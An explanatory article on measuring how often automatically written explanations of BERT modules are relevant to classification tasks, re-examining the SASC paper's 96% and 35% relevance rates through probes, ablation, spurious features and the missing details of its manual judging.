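# Judging whether automatic explanations of language-model modules are relevant to a classification task

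## What it means for an explanation to be relevant to a task

Language models turn each text into long lists of numbers at each layer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent, often by attaching a short description to a single internal part. For example, they might describe one neuron as responding to sports teams and another as responding to verbs of motion. Large models have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers now use another language model to write most of the descriptions.

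Suppose a program sorts news articles by topic and relies mainly on 25 parts of a language model. One can read the descriptions of those parts and count how many relate to news topics. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*, did this for the language model BERT. They found that 96% of the descriptions were relevant when the task was classifying news topics, but only 35% when it was classifying emotions in tweets. These percentages need careful interpretation because a description can fail to match a task for different reasons.

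### Modules and explanations

Singh and colleagues define a module as any function that takes in a text and returns one number. A neuron produces a number for every token (a word or piece of a word), so to treat it as a module, one must first average those numbers over the text or take the highest.

Neurons are the obvious modules to examine, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers usually attribute this to a model having to represent more properties of text than it has neurons, so that it spreads each property over several neurons. They therefore also look for better units, such as transformer factors. These are directions in BERT's activations found by dictionary learning, a method that rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of entries from a learned list.

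A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does something similar with a small neural network. If x is the list of activations at one layer, the network first computes f = ReLU(Ax + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then approximates the original list as x̂ = Cf + d. Training pushes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and its value measures how strongly the feature is present. The list f is much longer than x. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give 16,384 to 262,144 features as the usual range, with typically fewer than 1% active on any one input.

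An explanation is a short description, written by a language model, of the texts to which a module responds most strongly. Singh and colleagues run three-word sequences from a large body of text through the module, keep the 50 with the highest response, and give a random 30 of these to GPT-3 to summarise. GPT-3 writes five candidate explanations, and a scoring step picks the best. OpenAI published a similar method the same year. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), GPT-4 writes the explanation from the five excerpts that activate a neuron most. Both methods use only the texts that produce the strongest responses, so the explanation leaves out whatever makes the module respond moderately.

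### Probes and sparse linear classifiers

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that someone trains on a model's internal activations to predict a label. It computes a score

score = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where aᵢ is the value of module i on the text and wᵢ is a weight learned from labelled examples. A high score means a high probability of the label.

An ordinary probe trained on thousands of modules gives small weights to nearly all of them, which is too many for a person to interpret. A sparse linear classifier has non-zero weights for only a few. One way to train one is to add a penalty on the size of the weights that drives most of them to exactly zero. Another is to limit the number of non-zero weights directly. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) train probes with at most k non-zero weights, sometimes with k = 1. Finding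 the best k modules among thousands is computationally hard, so researchers often rank them first by a simple measure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) select the SAE features whose average values differ most between the two classes and train the probe only on those.

The classifier relies on the modules with the largest weights, but which modules those are depends on the choice of training examples. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the data contain only names of people, some politicians and some not, a module for anything political will work as well as a module for politicians. If the non-politician examples are random words, a module for people in general will also work as well.

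A probe can also use information that the language model does not. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that require a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, with models trained on tasks that do not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. A probe's weights therefore show which modules are useful for a task, but showing that the model uses them requires intervening on the model itself.

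### The five steps

Studies that report how many explanations are relevant to a task differ in their models and judges, but they share a procedure.

1. Choose a classification task, with labelled texts and a statement of what the labels mean.
2. Select the modules that a classifier for the task relies on, for example those with the largest weights in a sparse linear classifier.
3. Obtain an explanation of each selected module.
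4. Judge each explanation against the task. A person can do this, or a language model with written instructions (an LLM judge).
5. Report the relevance rate, which is the number of explanations judged relevant divided by the number examined. With 24 relevant explanations out of 25 the rate is 96%.

The third step works best with texts from a general collection. If the explaining model were given only news articles, almost any summary it wrote would sound like news, and the fourth step would test very little. But if the general collection contains no mathematics, a module for mathematics will get a poor explanation.

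### Accuracy, relevance and effect

The fourth step checks only whether the wording of the explanation relates to the task. An explanation can pass this check even if it is inaccurate or the module does not affect the classifier's output, so the explanation's accuracy and the module's effect each need a separate test.

An accurate explanation lets a reader predict when the module is active, whatever the task. The common test is to give the explanation to a language model, have it predict the module's activations on new texts, and compare the predictions with the real values. *NeuronScope* (2026) defines the score as the correlation between predicted and real activations. *C²R* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which an LLM judge predicts whether the feature is active in each of 15 unseen texts. Singh and colleagues have GPT-3 write ten sentences that fit the explanation and ten that do not,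 and measure how much more strongly the module responds to the first ten.

An explanation can score well on such a test and still be wrong much of the time. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of OpenAI's explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with a correlation of at least 0.8. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the test sentences that contained what the explanation described, and the explanations covered only 50% of the texts on which the neurons were active.

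OpenAI's test can miss an explanation that is too broad because it uses only five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. For example, if a neuron responds only to "2000" but its explanation reads "the years 2000 and 2001", the test reveals the mistake only when one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, about one test in 200 will reveal it. Writing sentences from the explanation, as Singh and colleagues do, makes this kind of error much easier to catch, but it can still fail to show that a module also responds to something the explanation leaves out.

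Whether a module affects the output is a causal question, and the standard test is ablation: switch the module off, by setting its value to zero or to its average, and see how the classifier's output changes. For a linear classifier built directly on module values the answer needs no experiment. Setting module i to zero lowers the score by wᵢaᵢ, so a module with a large weight that is rarely active makes no difference to most texts. When the classifier sits on top of a whole language model, a module in an early layer acts through everything that comes after it, and one has to run the model again. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect as

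effect = m(text, module set to zero) − m(text)

where m is some number computed from the output, such as the log-probability of the correct class.

An accurate explanation of a feature does not guarantee that the feature affects the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that even a correct account of when a feature is active does not tell us what suppressing it would change. Huang and colleagues tested for effects using prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the value of a supposed year neuron with its value on a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They found little or no such effect across their tasks. This may reflect the limits of single neurons more than flaws in the explanations, since a model can spread one concept over many neurons.

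An invented example shows how the three answers can combine. A newspaper trains a classifier to separate sports articles from business articles. All its business articles come from a news agency that opens every report with a dateline (the city and date in capitals) and closes it with the reporter's initials. The sports articles come from a website that prints neither.

| What the module responds to | Explanation | Accurate? | Wording related to the task? | Affects the output? |
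|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football clubs and results | "football clubs and match results" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tennis terms | "tennis vocabulary" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Datelines | "a city name followed by a date" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Semicolons | "semicolons" | Yes | No | No |
| Reporters' initials | "company news" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quotation marks | "interviews with athletes" | No | Yes | No |
| Company earnings | "names of months" | No | No | Yes |
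| Weather | "Scandinavian place names" | No | No | No |

The tennis module has no effect on the classification because a broader sports module is active on the same articles and the classifier gives tennis no separate weight. A selection step that ranks modules by how much their average activation differs between classes could still select the tennis module, and its explanation would then count as relevant.

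The dateline module is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data through a correlation that isn't part of the task. Its explanation is accurate and the classifier relies heavily on the module, but a judge who calls the explanation irrelevant is right. The classifier will go wrong when the agency sends a football report. Kantamneni and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. In three tasks built from AG News, a standard collection of news items sorted by topic, a single SAE feature separated the classes with an AUC of about 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) They attributed the feature's success to the length of the texts.

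The earnings module also looks irrelevant, but in this case because its explanation is faulty. The texts that activated it most were quarterly reports full of dates, and the explaining model described the months instead of the earnings. Kantamneni and colleagues also report a similar case, in which a feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

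A judge who sees only the explanations will mark both the dateline module and the earnings module irrelevant. Each lowers the relevance rate by the same amount, although the flaw is in the classifier for the dateline module and in the explanation for the earnings module. Testing each explanation on fresh texts would distinguish the two cases. The module for reporters' initials is a worse problem because its wrong explanation makes a spurious feature look sound and raises the relevance rate.

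### Why researchers want the judgement

Relevance to a task can partly check an explanation when the correct one is unknown. Singh and colleagues first tested their method on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known phrase, and it recovered the phrase in 88% of cases under favourable conditions. BERT and SAE features have no known correct explanations to compare against. But if a module helps a classifier tell sports from business, a correct explanation should probably mention something about sports or business.

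That expectation fails for spurious features, and it can also fail because the module has no describable meaning. Kim and colleagues therefore sort failures by their source. Sometimes the explanation misses a clear pattern, such as a shared word ending or topic. In other cases the problem is the feature itself, because it is active on unrelated texts or because two features split one concept arbitrarily. A better explanation would fix only the first kind of failure.

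Another use is to find spurious features that nobody thought to look for. In a dataset of human and machine-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature with an AUC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They made the same discovery by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe scored highest, so the method does not depend on sparse autoencoders.

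Relevance judgements can also be used to decide which features to keep or remove. *Less is Enough* (2026), a work on synthesizing data, has a language model rate features for task relevance and treats any feature rated below "Maybe" as irrelevant. Marks and colleagues ablate the features that a person judges irrelevant. This lets them correct an occupation classifier without knowing beforehand which unwanted signal it has picked up. However, a wrong explanation can lead someone to remove a useful feature. For example, anyone who trusted the label "names of months" would switch off one of the newspaper's best signals for business news. Marks and colleagues guard against this by reading the texts that activate a feature and checking which words the model predicts differently once the feature is off.

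## Explaining BERT modules and judging their relevance on three datasets

The figures of 96% and 35% come from a paper that was mainly about a method for writing explanations, called Summarize and Score (SASC). Singh and colleagues presented it at a workshop on explainable AI at NeurIPS 2023. They wanted SASC to work on any module, including models that predict how a small region of the brain responds to speech, so it uses only the module's responses to input texts and needs no access to its internals.

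Singh and colleagues checked the BERT explanations by comparing them with human-written explanations of the same modules and by judging their relevance to three classification tasks.

### How SASC writes and scores an explanation

SASC starts from a large collection of text. For BERT, Singh and colleagues used WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 9.2 million different three-word sequences (trigrams). SASC finds the 50 trigrams that the module responds to most strongly and gives GPT-3 a random 30 of them to summarize, so that the summary does not depend too heavily on the top few. It then tests each of the five candidate explanations on ten related and ten unrelated sentences and keeps the one with the highest score.

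The score is

explanation score = E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)], in units of σ_f

where f is the module, Text⁺ is the related text, Text⁻ is the unrelated text and E stands for the average. The unit σ_f is the standard deviation of the module's responses over the whole collection. Dividing by σ_f makes it possible to compare modules whose responses have different ranges. A score of 1σ_f means that related text raised the average response by one standard deviation compared with unrelated text.

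For a small invented example, take a module with σ_f = 0.5 and use three sentences of each kind instead of ten.

| Candidate | Responses to related sentences | Responses to unrelated sentences | Difference of the averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cooking" | 2.1, 1.7, 1.6 (average 1.8) | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 (average 0.3) | 1.5 | 3.0σ_f |
| "household objects" | 1.2, 0.7, 0.8 (average 0.9) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 (average 0.3) | 0.6 | 1.2σ_f |

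SASC would return "cooking" with a score of 3.0σ_f. The second candidate also has a positive score, because the module responds to sentences about household objects that are kitchen equipment.

An unsuitable text collection can mislead SASC. imodelsX, a Python library that includes the method, has a toy example in which the module only measures word length. The word list contains "red", "x" and "2" along with "hippopotamus", "elephant" and "rhinoceros", so the longest words are all animals and a summary of the top words will be about animals. The scoring step gives some protection, because sentences about animals are not usually longer than others and this explanation should score low. But SASC chooses only among the candidates that the top words suggested, and none of those is likely to mention length.

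Trigrams are also too short to show a pattern that runs over a whole sentence or depends on a word's position in the text. On the project page for *automated-brain-explanations*, the Microsoft repository that holds the SASC code, the developers say SASC is faster than OpenAI's method and better at describing meaning from limited data, but worse at finding patterns that depend on word order.

### Recovering known explanations

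Singh and colleagues built their 54 artificial modules from Instructor, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each module has a fixed phrase, such as "crime" or "sports news", and its response to a text is minus the distance between the embeddings of the text and the phrase, so the response is higher when the text is closer in meaning to the phrase.

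They ran the test in three settings. In the default setting, SASC drew its trigrams from a dataset about the module's subject. In the second, it drew them from one of the other datasets, chosen at random, which might contain little on that subject. In the third, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 3σ_f to the module's responses during the summarising step. They also ran a simpler method that summarises the top trigrams but does not use the score to choose among candidates.

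| Setting | SASC | Summary without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% |
| Mismatched text collection | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy responses | 68% | 46% |

These are the shares of explanations that matched the known one, averaged over the 54 modules and three random seeds. The scoring step helped in every setting, and most with noise, where it added 22 percentage points. Noise pushes irrelevant trigrams into the top 50, so some of the five candidates describe them, but those candidates do badly on the new sentences.

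A person decided whether each recovered explanation was essentially equivalent to the true one, guided by word patterns listed in the appendix of *Explaining black box text modules* (2023). For the module about people who need shelter, for example, an explanation passed the automatic check if it contained "shelter", "home" or "house". A person then corrected the check's errors, which were fairly rare. Some patterns are lenient, such as "abortion", which is enough for both the pro-life and pro-choice modules, so an explanation can pass even if it omits which side the texts take.

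The same appendix has a stricter check that involves no human judgement. A separate embedding model compared each recovered explanation with all 54 true descriptions. The correct description was the closest in 81.5% of cases and among the closest two in 88.9%. Some descriptions nearly repeat each other, as with the two modules about sport, so the lower first figure is not surprising.

Some of the incorrect explanations were close. For example, SASC explained the "derogatory" module as "negative language and criticism". Others missed the pattern entirely, such as "language" for a module that responds to ungrammatical text. Explanations with higher scores were correct more often, so the score gives some indication of reliability.

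The 88% is probably too high an estimate of how well SASC does on BERT, whose modules may be more complicated than the artificial ones. Singh and colleagues built each artificial module to respond to one subject that fits in a short phrase.

### Transformer factors

Singh and colleagues examined BERT modules called transformer factors, using a set that Yun and colleagues had released in 2021.

BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and it does so 13 times, once at its input layer and once after each of its 12 processing layers. Yun and colleagues collected these lists for the tokens of a large body of Wikipedia text, from all 13 layers together, and ran dictionary learning on the whole collection. The result was a dictionary of 1,500 directions, d₁ to d₁₅₀₀, whose weighted sum approximates the list x for any token:

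x ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α₁₅₀₀d₁₅₀₀

The directions stay fixed, and the coefficient α tells how strongly a factor is present in the token.

Singh and colleagues get one number for a whole text by choosing a layer, averaging all the tokens' lists at that layer, solving for the average's 1,500 coefficients, and taking the coefficient of the factor they want. Each combination of a factor and a layer is a module, so 1,500 factors and 13 layers give 19,500 modules.

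These 19,500 modules are not independent, because all the layers share one dictionary. Factor 30 at layer 2 and factor 30 at layer 4 are the same direction measured at two points in the model, and SASC describes both as "leaving or being left". When a classifier relies on one factor at several layers, a reader may therefore count nearly the same explanation several times. However, a factor's explanations can also differ between layers, since the same direction may respond to different things later in the model.

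The explanation score averaged 1.77σ_f over all layers and fell with depth. SASC relies on trigrams, and the late layers may respond more to context that three words cannot supply. Their factors could also be harder to describe.

### Comparison with explanations written by people

Singh and colleagues compared SASC's explanations with 31 that Yun and colleagues had written by hand for some of the factors. They scored both sets with SASC's own formula. SASC's explanation scored higher for 61% of these factors, and its average score was 1.6σ_f, compared with 1.0σ_f for the human explanations. They conclude that the two sets are of similar quality, but warn that the way GPT-3 generates the test sentences may bias the comparison.

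The individual scores support the cautious reading. The 61% means that SASC won on 19 of 31 factors, and if the two methods were equally good, it would win 19 or more about one time in seven. Its higher average depends on two factors with scores of 11.19 and 9.83. Without them, the SASC average drops to about 1.0σ_f and the human average rises to about 1.1σ_f. SASC also had an advantage because it had already used this score to choose the best of five candidates, while each human explanation was a single attempt by someone who was not trying to maximise the score.

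The scores are also sensitive to wording. For factor 30 at layer 4, the human explanation "left. Verb. leaving, exiting" scored 4.44σ_f, while SASC's "leaving or being left" scored only 0.90σ_f, though it means almost the same. GPT-3 may have repeated the word "left" more often when given the dictionary-style explanation, in which case the module was responding to the word itself.

One of the two very high scores may be an accident of the same kind. The human explanation of factor 195 at layer 10, that it responds to nouns in a row, as in a list, scored −0.83σ_f. SASC's explanation, "different aspects of culture, such as art, music, literature, history, and technology", scored 9.83σ_f, but it is itself a list of nouns. If GPT-3 copied that form when it wrote the related sentences, the module would have responded strongly to them even if it has nothing to do with culture. A person judging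 relevance from the wording alone would have no reason to doubt SASC's explanation and might well count it as relevant to a task about technology news.

### The relevance experiment

Singh and colleagues used three datasets that are common in research on text classification.

- Emotion contains tweets with one of six labels: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear or surprise.
- AG News contains news items with one of four labels: world, sports, business, or science and technology.
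- SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, with the label positive or negative.

For each dataset, they computed the values of all 19,500 modules on every text and trained a sparse logistic regression to predict the labels. They took the 25 modules with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, and judged by hand what share of their SASC explanations was relevant to the task. They averaged the results over three random fits of the classifier.

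With more than two labels, logistic regression learns a separate set of coefficients for each label. Singh and colleagues chose the 25 largest across all labels, so some labels may have none. Most of the 25 could belong to one label that is easy to recognise from a few factors. They also do not mention putting the modules on a common scale before training. Without that step, a large coefficient may only compensate for a module's small values, so the 25 largest coefficients may not belong to the 25 modules that most influence the classifier's output.

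The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on new texts, followed by the relevance rates for the top 25 modules and for the shorter lists in the appendix. The guessing row shows the accuracy of choosing a label at random.

| | Emotion | AG News | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 0.75 ± 0.001 | 0.81 ± 0.001 | 0.84 ± 0.001 |
| Accuracy of guessing | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Relevance rate, top 10 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.80 ± 0.14 |
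| Relevance rate, top 15 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.13 |
| Relevance rate, top 20 | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.55 ± 0.10 |
| Relevance rate, top 25 | 0.35 ± 0.082 | 0.96 ± 0.033 | 0.44 ± 0.086 |

All three classifiers do far better than guessing, including the one for Emotion, where about two thirds of the explanations looked irrelevant. A low relevance rate therefore does not mean the classifier failed to learn the task.

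Three fits with 25 modules each give 75 explanations per dataset. The rates correspond to about 26 relevant explanations for Emotion, 72 for AG News and 33 for SST2. These counts are small, and many of the 75 explanations may repeat one another because the fits can select the same modules and the layers share one dictionary.

Singh and colleagues label the ± values as standard errors of the mean, but they look more like standard deviations, which describe how much single fits differ from each other. For example, the top-15 rate for AG News averages 0.98 over three fits of 15 modules, which is possible only if two fits had 15 relevant explanations and one had 14. The standard error of those three rates is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.03, matching the table. The other values are also consistent with standard deviations. If that is what they are, the averages are somewhat more certain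 than the label implies, and the results of the single fits can be worked out as 6, 9 and 11 relevant explanations out of 25 for Emotion, and 23, 24 and 25 for AG News.

On this reading, the relevance rate for Emotion ranged from 24% to 44% depending on the random seed, while test accuracy hardly changed. Different selections of modules seem to give almost the same accuracy, though they differ in how many of their explanations look relevant. A relevance rate from a single fit could be off by about ten percentage points on Emotion or SST2.

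The gap between AG News and the other two datasets is much too large for this kind of variation to explain. But variation could explain the gap between Emotion and SST2, which is only nine points in the top 25, where the single fits of the two datasets overlap. The gap widens to 30 points in the top 10, but that comparison involves only 30 explanations for each dataset.

### How the rate changes with the number of modules

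The rate falls on every dataset as the list gets longer, but by very different amounts. On SST2 it drops from 80% for the top 10 to 44% for the top 25, so reporting only the top 10 would have made the SST2 explanations look almost twice as relevant. On AG News it stays above 95% at every length. The three datasets rank in the same order at every length, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any individual percentage.

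In absolute numbers, an average SST2 fit had 8 relevant explanations in the top 10, 11 in the top 20 and still 11 in the top 25. The last five places added next to nothing. (The one SST2 list that Singh and colleagues printed does not quite fit this, because the explanation in 24th place is about "negative emotions such as hatred, disgust, and violence" and would presumably count.)

This decline is some evidence that the judgements reflect a real connection. If the person judging had accepted nearly every explanation, the rate would have stayed high further down the list. Instead, it fell where the coefficients were smaller and the classifier relied less on each module. Emotion shows the same pattern more weakly. However, someone who reads a list in order of importance might also become less willing to see a connection towards the end.

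For AG News, the longer lists do not help in the same way, because almost every explanation was judged relevant at every length. The classifier may have found 25 good modules for news topics. But sorting news is such a broad task that most explanations of BERT factors might be judged relevant to it, whether or not the classifier uses those factors.

### Details missing from the paper

Singh and colleagues describe the relevance judgement only as "manual inspection". They give no written rule for what counts as relevant, whereas for the artificial modules they printed word patterns. The explanations they accepted include "injury or impairment" for Emotion and "geography" for AG News, neither of which names a label of its task. A stricter reader could reject both, even though people tweet sadly about injuries and world news is full of place names. The rates therefore depend on how strict the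 judge is, and other researchers cannot apply the same standard without a written rule.

The paper also does not report how many people made the judgements or how often they agreed. If one person judged all 225 explanations, the rates reflect that person's idea of relevance. A second person's judgements would have shown how much the 35% for Emotion depends on who is judging.

There is also no mention of blinding, which means hiding from the judge which modules a classifier had selected. Someone who already knows that an emotion classifier relies on a module will tend to look for a reason and can usually find one, especially when the explanation is vague. This effect would raise the rate on all three datasets, though not necessarily by the same amount.

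The most important omission is the relevance rate for factors chosen at random. If a reader would connect 10% of all BERT explanations with news topics, then 96% among the selected modules would be strong evidence that the classifier relies on news-related modules. If the reader would connect 80% of them, 96% would be much weaker evidence. Without this baseline, the results for Emotion and SST2 could look weaker than they are. A rate of 35% is low in absolute terms but would be impressive if only 3% of random explanations had anything to do with emotions.

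When Singh and colleagues sorted the BERT explanations by subject for a separate analysis, they left out every factor with a score below 1σ_f because those explanations were less likely to be correct. They do not describe a similar cut-off for the relevance experiment, so inaccurate explanations may have raised or lowered its rates.

### Released material and later use

The appendix of *Explaining black box text modules* includes 75 of the 225 relevance judgements. For one fit per dataset, it lists all 25 explanations with their coefficients and marks the relevant ones in green, so readers can judge the same explanations and compare their results.

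Singh and colleagues refer readers to the repository microsoft/automated-explanations for the code and the full set of explanations. It is now called automated-brain-explanations, and its project page is mostly about neuroscience. Microsoft describes SASC there as one of several methods and does not mention the relevance labels.

The follow-up work on that page includes generative causal testing, which Antonello, Singh and colleagues introduced in 2024. Researchers use a model that predicts a brain region's activity to derive a short explanation of what the region responds to. They then have a language model write new texts that fit the explanation, and measure the region's response to them. Microsoft Research was still presenting this work in June 2026, in *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* (2026). The procedure resembles SASC's scoring step, with a person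 in a brain scanner in place of the module. It tests whether an explanation is accurate, not whether it is relevant to a task.

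## Why the relevance rate was 96% for news topics and 35% for emotions

Singh and colleagues note that many AG News explanations match a label directly. For example, "professional sports teams" matches sports, and "financial investments" matches business. They give no reason for the lower rates on Emotion and SST2.

The paper prints a list of 25 modules for one fit per dataset. These lists allow tests of several possible causes that the paper does not discuss, but the results are rough because the lists are short.

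### What the classifiers selected

Fourteen of the 25 explanations in the AG News list mention sport. Most of the other 11 are about places or history, or are very vague, such as "activity or process". None of the 25 mentions business or technology, so the "financial investments" example must come from one of the other two fits.

Most of the explanations in the SST2 list are about things that are wrong, missing or hateful. Twenty-two of the 25 coefficients are negative, including those for "something being incorrect or wrong" and "hatred and violence", so a negative coefficient presumably counts towards a negative review. The three modules with positive coefficients are explained as "air and sequencing", "two or more words" and "catching or catching something", none of which is obviously connected with praise.

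The Emotion list is harder to summarise. The explanation with the largest coefficient is "types of road interchanges", and the next is "fame". Only two of the 25 explanations name a feeling, and both describe the same factor.

| In the printed list of 25 | Emotion | AG News | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct factors | 23 | 13 | 17 |
| Entries for the most frequent factor | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| Entries from layer 0 | 13 | 2 | 12 |
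| Entries from layers 10 to 12 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

### Broad and narrow labels

Almost any phrase about a place, a person or an event fits one of the AG News labels, because the label "world" has no clear limit. The Emotion labels are all feelings, so a phrase about places or history does not fit any of them.

The published rates show that the judge read the AG News labels generously. It accepted every top-10 explanation in all three fits, including "activity or process", which is tenth in the printed list. The top-20 rate of 98% means it rejected one explanation in 60, so it accepted at least three of "such", "locations", "history in some way" and "different aspects of life, such as activities, people, places, and objects", which are all in the top 20.

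Three explanations in the AG News list have no visible connection to news: "such", "end with the word until", and one about unknown words. If the three fits had 23, 24 and 25 relevant explanations, as seems likely from the ± values, the judge rejected at most two in any fit and must have accepted at least one of these three explanations.

The same difference in breadth appears when each list is judged against the other tasks. None of the 25 AG News explanations mentions a feeling, but the Emotion list includes "history", "russia and russian culture" and "location of a campus or facility", which are similar to explanations in the AG News list. The SST2 list includes "government, law, or politics in some way" and an explanation about science or mathematics, both of which fit the news labels better than most of the explanations selected for AG News.

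The wording of SASC's prompt to GPT-3 may add to this advantage. The prompt is "What is a common theme among these phrases?" A theme is usually a subject, such as sport or geography, and the classes in AG News are subjects. The classes in Emotion and SST2 are feelings or opinions, which GPT-3 might not mention even when the phrases share them.

Broad labels explain only part of the gap. Suppose a strict reader accepts an AG News explanation only if it names sport, business, science, technology or a particular country. That reader would accept 15 of the 25 (60%). If Emotion explanations must likewise name a feeling, only 2 of 25 pass (8%). The strict rule removes eight to ten of the AG News explanations that the judge accepted, but AG News is still 52 percentage points ahead of Emotion.

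### The same factor at several layers

Factor 378 takes up ten of the 25 entries for AG News. SASC describes it as sports teams at every layer from 0 to 8, with small changes in wording, and as "locations" at layer 10. Its ten coefficients make up 44% of the list's total, ignoring signs.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, give a reason to expect such repeats. Each BERT layer adds its result to what it receives from the layer below, so information from early layers remains in later ones. For each factor and layer, Yun and colleagues averaged the 1,000 largest coefficients. This average changed smoothly from layer to layer, and a strong factor from an early layer faded gradually. A classifier that can use all 13 layers therefore has many similar copies of the same signal to choose from.

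Counting each factor once, under a strict and a lenient standard, shows how much this matters. The strict standard for SST2 requires a feeling or an opinion about quality. Injury, error, caution and breakage also count under the lenient standard for Emotion, as do injury, error, absence, negation and poverty for SST2. For AG News, the lenient row uses the standard of the original judge, which accepted at least 23 of 25.

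| Standard | Counting | Emotion | AG News | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | every entry | 7 of 25 (28%) | at least 23 of 25 (92%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Lenient | each factor once | 5 of 23 (22%) | at least 11 of 13 (85%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Strict | every entry | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Strict | each factor once | 1 of 23 (4%) | 5 of 13 (38%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Repetition matters most for SST2. Five of its entries are the same factor, for hatred and other negative emotions; three are another, for errors; and three are a third, for negation or absence. Counting each factor once lowers SST2's lenient rate from 52% to 29%, compared with 22% for Emotion, so most of SST2's lead over Emotion in these lists comes from repeats.

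AG News leads for a different reason. The judge also accepted most of its factors that appear only once, so the lenient rate hardly changes when each factor is counted once. Under the strict standard, repetition accounts for about 20 points of the AG News rate, but the remaining 38% is still well above the rates for the other two datasets.

### Modules that track single words

Layer 0 is BERT's input layer, where a token's list of numbers depends mostly on the token itself and little on the words around it. Yun and colleagues show this with factor 30, which at layer 0 responds to the word "left" in every sense, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. At layer 2 it responds mostly to "left" as a verb, and by layer 4 the word means leaving in all the top examples.

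If the classifiers selected modules evenly from all 13 layers, about two of every 25 would come from layer 0. AG News has two, but SST2 has 12 and Emotion has 13. Many of the explanations for these layer 0 modules name a single word or spelling, such as "thrice", "civil", "ashore" and "end in oss or osses", and a single word seldom matches a label.

By the lenient standard, only one of the 13 layer-0 explanations for Emotion is relevant, compared with 6 of the 12 from later layers. For SST2, 5 of the 12 layer-0 explanations are relevant, compared with 8 of the 13 from later layers. If only two of each dataset's modules came from layer 0, as with AG News, and the rates for layer 0 and later layers stayed the same, the overall relevance rate would rise from 28% to about 47% for Emotion and from 52% to about 60% for SST2. By this estimate, the difference in layers accounts for less than a third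 of the gap between Emotion and AG News, and about a fifth of the gap between SST2 and AG News.

It is less clear why layer-0 modules fill the lists for these two classifiers. Later layers may add less for reviews and tweets than for news, because a single word such as "terrible" can settle whether a review is negative, while many words in a news item indicate its topic. This fits the lists, but Singh and colleagues do not test it. Another possible explanation is that coefficients are larger at layer 0 because the factors take smaller values there. This seems less likely, since it should have filled the AG News list with layer-0 modules too.

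### The choice of 25 modules

The table shows how many explanations the judge accepted in each part of the ranking, added up over the three fits for each dataset. These counts are calculated from the rounded rates, including those for shorter lists.

| Position in the ranking | Emotion | AG News | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| 11 to 15 | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
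| 16 to 20 | 4 of 15 (27%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| 21 to 25 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| 11 to 25 together | 11 of 45 (24%) | 42 of 45 (93%) | 9 of 45 (20%) |

SST2's lead over Emotion comes entirely from the first 15 positions. From position 16 on, Emotion leads by only three relevant explanations. Over positions 11 to 25, the two datasets have almost the same number of relevant explanations.

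The gap between AG News and Emotion is already 50 points in the top 10, so the cut-off cannot explain it. The cut-off does widen the gap, since Emotion runs out of relevant explanations and AG News does not. Even in the last five positions, the judge accepted 13 of 15 explanations for AG News. One of the printed explanations in those positions is "specific things, such as places, organizations, or activities", so broad labels are at least part of the reason.

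The Emotion coefficients have no clear cutoff. They fall only about 10% from the 11th module (483) to the 25th (436), so the next few modules probably have almost the same weight. Including them would lower the relevance rate further if the trend continued. The SST2 coefficients fall more steeply, from 863 for the first module to 411 for the 11th and 329 for the last.

### Inaccurate explanations

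SASC's explanation scores are lower in the later layers. If inaccurate explanations were the main cause of low relevance, the dataset with the most late-layer modules should have the lowest relevance rate. But AG News, with a rate of 96%, has nine modules from layers 10 to 12, while Emotion, with a rate of 35%, has four and SST2 has one.

The explanations of these nine AG News modules are mostly vague. Two are "sports", but the others include "activity or process", "such" and "locations". A vague explanation is often judged relevant when the labels are broad and irrelevant when they are narrow, so poor explanations may have raised the relevance rate for AG News while lowering it for the other two datasets.

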